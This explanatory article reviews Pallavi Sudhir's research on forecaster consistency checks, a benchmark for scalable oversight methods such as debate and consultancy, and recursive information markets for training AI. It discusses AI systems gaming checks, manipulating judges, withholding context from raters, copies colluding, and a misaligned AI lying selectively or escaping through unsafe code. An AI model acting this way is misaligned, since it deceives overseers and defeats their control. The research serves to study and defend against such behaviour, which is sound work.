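Pallavi Sudhir, who developed the checks and measures with Paleka, also designed a program to repair such contradictions. ArbitrageForecaster asks a model several related questions, finds the prices that the trader would move to, and returns the corrected forecast. If the model gives a question 50% and a rephrased version 60%, the program answers about 55%. This doesn't guarantee consistency. Asked the rephrased version, the program rephrases it again, and if the model gives that third version 70%, the answer is about 65%. Applying the program to its own output helps, but it multiplies the number of calls to the model. (Pallavi Sudhir also maintains costly, a Python package that estimates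 the cost of such workflows before anyone runs them.)

In tests with GPT-4o mini, the program reduced contradictions on the checks it was correcting for. It did not reliably reduce them on other checks or make the forecasts more accurate. This weakens the case for training models to be consistent, since a model could learn to pass the checks without learning anything about the world. For example, a forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and rephrasing checks. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose checks that the model is likely to fail, an approach Pallavi Sudhir has also recommended on LessWrong as an answer to Goodhart's law.

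They also released 3,000 groups of questions that resolve by the end of 2028, so people could compare forecasters years before the answers were known. Ezra Karger and colleagues took the more direct approach the same year with ForecastBench, an automatically updating test of forecasting.

### Measuring whether honesty pays

Berkeley SPAR, an AI safety research programme, connected the collaborators on both the forecasting paper and an April 2025 workshop paper on scalable oversight. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) partly funded the forecasting project, and Anthropic funded the oversight project. Arjun Panickssery of ZemblaAI started and advised the oversight project. Pallavi Sudhir broadened it into a general benchmark and developed its framework and measures, and Jackson Kaunismaa, who listed MATS as an affiliation, ran the main experiments.

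In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) wanted a fair way to compare methods of oversight. The best known is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, who may be a person or another AI. Earlier experiments had measured how often the judge was right. A judge who believed whatever an AI chose to say would provide no oversight, but would score very well on this measure because current models mostly choose the truth (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 90% of the time on a sample of school maths problems).

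Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. They run each question twice, telling the AI to argue for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in the other. If the judge gives the AI's answer an 80% chance of being correct when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, the difference is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives 100% both times, so the difference is zero.

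For the main results, they used a version without logarithms, which simplifies to twice the gap between the two probabilities, so the highest possible score is 2. The questions were 100 school maths problems, each with a plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The agents were two Claude models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one.

| Method | What the judge hears | Score |
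|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | Two AIs on opposite sides | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | Nothing | 1.24 |
| "Propaganda" | One AI's argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | One AI, which the judge can question | 0.28 to 0.37 |

"Propaganda" is a simple model of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains an AI model on people's ratings of its outputs. Propaganda did no better than letting the judge decide unaided. Debate did best, but its lead over the unaided judge was fairly small, and the experiment used only one judge model and one kind of problem, school maths. Extra rounds of debate made no significant difference, perhaps because the problems were too simple to need them.

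The poor result for consultancy is more striking. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute it to the conversation, which they think gives the AI more chances to manipulate the judge. That may be right, but the consultants' prompt, unlike the other agents', also said that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct, which could account for some of the gap.

More persuasive debaters also gave truth a larger advantage, which the paper presents as a hopeful sign that debate will keep working as models improve. Part of this trend is built into the definitions. The measure of persuasiveness assumes that an agent leans towards whichever side scores better. When two identical debaters argue simultaneously, the judge's probabilities for the right and wrong answers add to 1. If the judge already favours the right answer, moving the judge further towards it raises both the persuasiveness score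 and the advantage of truth.

The models in these experiments also argued for wrong answers only because their prompts told them to. An AI with aims of its own might choose its lies more carefully and lie only when the stakes were high. The paper acknowledges that its results depend on how well models can imitate misaligned behaviour, and suggests that future work look at the worst scores as well as the average. A method that rewards honesty on 99 questions out of 100 could still let through the one piece of unsafe code that allows an AI to escape.

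## Information markets as a way to oversee AI

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, so the reward depends on what the raters know. Suppose an AI recommends a dehumidifier and cites a positive review that the manufacturer paid for. A rater who doesn't know about the payment approves the answer, and the AI gets a high reward. The AI may have had this information, but mentioning it would probably have lowered the reward.

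In 2024, Pallavi Sudhir proposed on LessWrong that an AI's training reward be its profit from selling information, rather than a rating. The AI would offer information to a buyer with a decision to make, and other sellers could offer information about that information. The proposal led to a working web server and a 2026 workshop paper with Long Tran-Thanh, who also co-wrote the earlier papers on markets.

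### Opponents that adapt

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. A school judged on exam results may teach little except the exam, and a model trained on ratings may learn to please raters. Pallavi Sudhir argued on LessWrong that the law applies only to a fixed target. If the target is the outcome of a game, the other players can respond to each new trick. It is enough for them to keep finding cases that expose the model's tricks, even if the target doesn't improve steadily. Pallavi Sudhir thinks this is why any reasonable method of scalable oversight will involve several agents, as debate does.

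One reader replied that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to judge the contest or choose the hard cases, and the model can learn to exploit that person instead. The reader also compared the arrangement to a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other, and warned that one side tends to dominate. In nature, predators that eat too many of their prey starve, which restores the balance, but predators with several prey species can hunt one to extinction.

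Both points seem right. An information market partly addresses the first by giving opponents a reason to tell the judge what the model left out, but it does little about the second.

### A buyer that can forget

Information is hard to sell because of the buyer's inspection paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described. You can't tell what a piece of information is worth until you have seen it, and then you no longer need to pay for it. In his post, Pallavi Sudhir attributes this to people being unable to promise to forget. He mentions John Wentworth's suggestion that buyers could decide while on a drug that blocks new memories. A language model can inspect the information and decide without remembering it afterward, so it doesn't need such a drug.

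Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, had already built a simulated market, the Information Bazaar, on this principle. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget. Sellers' agents search their documents and reply with priced offers that include the full text. The buyer's agent narrows these down to three, reads them and decides which to buy. The software then erases everything the agent rejected, so the buyer sees only what the agent paid for. The agent can also use its purchases to generate follow-up questions.

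The goods were passages from 725 research papers on language models. The language model Llama 2 wrote a question based on each passage, and the team kept the best 110 questions. The right purchase for each question was the passage it came from. When agents could read the passages and not just the titles, Llama 2 bought the right passage and nothing else 18% more often, GPT-4 17% more often and GPT-3.5 only 5% more often. GPT-4, acting as judge, also rated the final answers higher for the same spending when agents could inspect the passages. Without inspection, the answers stopped improving once agents had spent about $50 in market credits.

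The agents sometimes made poor purchases. GPT-3.5 often paid for two rewordings of the same passage, unless its prompt told it to imagine an argument between one character who wanted the best information and another who wanted to save money. Llama 2 bought surprisingly few cheap passages. These are old models, and current ones would probably do better.

The forgetting is more of a problem. It works in the Bazaar because the market controls the buyers' agents, but a buyer with a private agent could keep a copy of the information. In a post, Pallavi Sudhir points out that purchases also leak information. People are more likely to buy evidence that Bigfoot exists than evidence that it doesn't, so anyone who sees a purchase can guess what the buyer learned. Pallavi Sudhir expected this to matter less in AI training, where developers control who receives what.

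### Inspecting the information about the information

An agent that reads a review before buying it still doesn't know what other people could say about the review. Pallavi Sudhir's post gives the example of an advertisement saying that only 5 of 1,000 appliances failed a test. The figure sounds impressive until somebody adds that the industry average is 1 in 1,000. The post proposes letting the inspecting agent go back to the market for information about what it is inspecting. Another agent would then inspect that information, and so on.

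Suppose the dehumidifier costs £100, and is worth £150 to you if it is reliable and nothing if it isn't. You think there is a 50% chance that it is reliable, so buying it would lose you £25 on average. A seller offers you a review for £5. In the Bazaar, your agent reads the review and raises the estimate to 90%, which means buying the machine would now gain you £35 on average. The agent therefore buys the review, and you buy the machine.

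In the recursive version, the purchase goes differently:

1. Before deciding, your agent asks the market for information about the review. Another seller offers a note for £2, which reveals that the manufacturer paid the reviewer and chose the unit to test.
2. A second agent reads both the review and the note, and puts the chance back at 50%. If it rejects the note, the first agent will buy the review and you will buy the machine, for an average loss of £30. It therefore buys the note.
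3. The first agent, which now has the note, rejects the review.
4. You see the note, keep your £100 and have spent £2.

The reviewer earns nothing and so has less reason to write such reviews. In the 2024 design, sellers also bid for the agent's attention, and the winner covered the cost of reading the offer, much as advertisers pay for space on a search page. The algorithm in the 2026 paper has no such auction.

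### Extrapolated volition

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) worked out the mathematics in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*. They presented the paper's ideas at the 2026 Games, Agents, and Incentives Workshop, held in Cyprus on 26 May. A person's "extrapolated volition" is what they would want if they knew more. In the paper, a buyer's extrapolated volition is the value they would put on a piece of information if they were as well informed as the seller. For an AI's overseer, it is what they would choose if they knew everything the AI knows.

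The paper measures the value of information by how much it improves a decision. This is the value of the choice you make with the information, minus the value of the choice you would have made without it, minus the information's price. Choosing which information to buy is also a decision, so further information can improve it.

The obvious way to extend the Bazaar, applying it to itself and using each purchase only for the decision one step before it, fails in the paper's example about food. You can eat boiled legumes (the best option), rice (unhealthy) or raw legumes (poisonous). Sellers offer the facts that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. Another seller, whose information is meant to help you choose between these facts, offers the fact that boiling removes the toxins. Under the simple scheme, you know about boiling while you shop for facts but have forgotten it when you choose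 what to eat. The best you can do is to learn that legumes are toxic and eat rice. Under the recursive protocol, you keep all the information you bought, so you boil the legumes.

According to the paper's main theorem about markets, a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with the recursive protocol as with any other "admissible" rule for buying information. A rule is admissible if no decision uses information that sellers offered to help with it, unless the buyer paid for that information. For example, the first agent can't read the £2 note for free.

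The words "doesn't yet know" are important because once you have seen the review and the note, you would rather have bought neither and saved £2. The theorem also assumes that buyers reason perfectly about probabilities, that everyone starts from the same beliefs and that inspection costs nothing beyond the price of what the buyer purchases. It stops the recursion at a fixed depth and takes the sellers' offers as given, although real sellers would probably change them once they knew how buyers chose.

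The proof takes any rival rule and replaces its decisions one at a time with the protocol's, starting with the final choice. Each replacement is supposed to leave the buyer no worse off, because the protocol picks the best option given the information in hand. This seems to leave out that a purchase can act as a signal. Suppose the market always has either a free endorsement of the review or the £2 warning. A rival rule could take the endorsement whenever there is one and reject the review otherwise, which would avoid bad reviews without paying £2. The protocol as the paper defines it uses only the contents of what it has bought, so it has to buy the warning. The first agent could draw conclusions from what the second agent chose not to buy, but its best choice would then depend on the second agent's strategy, which the proof doesn't allow for. The theorem probably needs a narrower definition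 of "admissible".

### Paying an AI for what it adds

Sellers in a market mostly offer information they already have, but an AI in training has to produce it, and developers can run as many copies of the AI as they like. The paper therefore gives a second mechanism for training. One copy gives the human rater some information, a second copy can add to it, and so on until adding more has no expected reward. After each step, the rater notes what they would now decide. At the end, the rater uses everything they have heard to judge how much each step improved the decision. Each copy's reward is the improvement from its step minus the price of its information.

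An example in the paper shows why the judging has to wait until the end. A rater forecasting an event thinks it has a 10% chance. A persuasive claim raises this to 40%, but further context would lower it to 20%. The table shows the average rewards under logarithmic scoring if the information is free and nobody has anything else to add.

| What the copies provide | Final forecast | First copy's reward | Second copy's reward |
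|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 40% | 0.31 | 0 |
| The claim, then the context from the second copy | 20% | −0.05 | 0.09 |
| The claim and the context together | 20% | 0.04 | 0 |

(The paper compares only the gains if the event happens, which leads to the same conclusion.)

A rater who scored the claim on its own would give it 0.31, so the AI would learn to leave out the context. In the new mechanism, a second copy of the AI earns 0.09 by supplying the context, and the claim turns out to be worse than saying nothing. If the first copy expects this, it will include the context itself.

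The table also shows why the number of copies can't be fixed. The copies would earn the most in total if they all withheld the context, and a last copy that nobody could contradict might withhold it too. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect the possibility of one more copy to prevent such collusion.

The equilibrium result generalizes the example. If every copy plays as well as possible, the first copy gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, allowing for replies to the addition, replies to those replies and so on. If several options meet this test, it gives the one the rater finds most valuable, and all the other copies stay silent. The result describes perfect players but does not show that training would produce them, so the reader's worry about unstable contests remains. The raters are also ideal reasoners who go wrong only because they lack information, while real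 people can have all the facts and still fall for a bad argument.

### The link to market making

The authors describe the mechanism as a generalization of Evan Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* (2020). In that proposal, one model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question, and a second model looks for an argument that will move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The first model is like a market maker who sets a price, and the second is like a trader who profits by moving it. The two repeat this until the prediction stops changing, which suggests that no remaining argument would change the person's mind. The developers then keep the first model and discard the second.

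Hubinger's trader has to be "myopic", meaning that it maximizes only the reward from its current move. Otherwise it could release its information in tiny pieces and collect a reward for each. The 2026 mechanism is less vulnerable to this because its rewards add up to the total improvement in the decision, however many pieces the information comes in. It also covers any decision. Hubinger's basic version covers yes-or-no questions, though Hubinger had already sketched a version for open-ended answers.

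Both proposals also have the weakness that a person may stop changing their mind without having reached the right answer, as one reader noted in a comment on Hubinger's post. Hubinger acknowledged that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones and hoped letting the models question each other would help.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also admit that defending a correct argument can cost more than the decision is worth. Suppose a rater wrongly prefers option A to option B. A correct argument for B costs little to produce, and so does a misleading reply that makes A look better again, but answering that reply costs 100 units. The decision is worth only 1 unit, so no copy will pay for the answer. The first copy can predict this, so it never makes the correct argument, and the rater stays with A.

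The authors hope to prove that the loss from such failures can't exceed the cost of defending the right answer. This would be reassuring when the truth is easy to defend, but in their example it would only guarantee that a decision worth 1 unit loses no more than 100. The guarantee would be weakest for long, technical arguments, where people most need help overseeing AI.

### Would buyers pay for oversight?

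A critic raised a broader objection in *marketic agents project intro*, a discussion on LessWrong. The critic argued that real markets often have harmful side effects, and asked how a market for AI could make sure it paid for good things and not for things merely labelled good. The critic thought it was already clear that the design would be "catastrophically misaligned".

Pallavi Sudhir replied that markets generally do what their consumers want, so humans should be the consumers. A virtual market can be designed without many of the usual causes of market failure, although the gap in knowledge between buyers and sellers still needs a solution. Sellers might trick the consumers, but if any method of oversight works, consumers will buy information from it and the AIs will learn to expect this. Pallavi Sudhir also asked for evidence that the design was misaligned, since nobody had shown this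 even for ordinary training.

The critic's certainty does seem unjustified. But the reply depends on people knowing when they need oversight, and someone who has just fallen for a trick may see no reason to pay for a second opinion. The recursive protocol helps because the agent asks for information about every offer, suspicious-looking or not. It still relies on somebody having the correction and finding it worth selling.

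### The software

Pallavi Sudhir has written a server that runs the recursive protocol. Ecosyste.ms' *infonomy-server* reproduces its documentation. Buyers post a decision they need help with, and the server passes it to sellers who have said they are interested in that kind of question. A seller can be a person or a bot, and a bot either gives a fixed reply or calls a language model. Each offer has a public part and a private part. If the buyer asks for an inspection, a language model reads the private part and can post its own questions to the market before deciding whether to buy it.

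The 2026 paper suggests using the server for question-and-answer sites, product inspections, fact-checks on web pages and evidence for forecasters. When Ecosyste.ms last recorded the project, it was still a prototype. It had a user interface, account balances and spending limits, but its to-do list included:

- automated tests
- payments
- a better login system
- a safer way to handle users' access keys for language models, which could leak
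- verified information
- an initial set of buyers and sellers

The last two matter most for the idea itself, because a correction is only useful if the agent can tell that it is true, and the protocol protects nobody if there are no sellers to offer one. The record shows no copies of the code made by other users.

### Training experiments

No experiment on record has trained a model on the profits from a recursive information market. The 2026 paper contains theory and software but no training results. Work on market making has come a little closer to such an experiment. Holmes (2024) showed in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* that freely available language models could fill the roles in Hubinger's proposal, but hadn't yet implemented the training steps. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), language models act as traders who update a shared probability as they add evidence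 or steps of reasoning.

As a fairly simple first experiment, researchers could train one model on ordinary ratings and another on market rewards, using questions with known answers, and compare how often each model gives facts that count against its advice without being asked. Pallavi Sudhir lists "Reinforcement Learning from Recursive Information Market Feedback" as a current project on the Warwick page.
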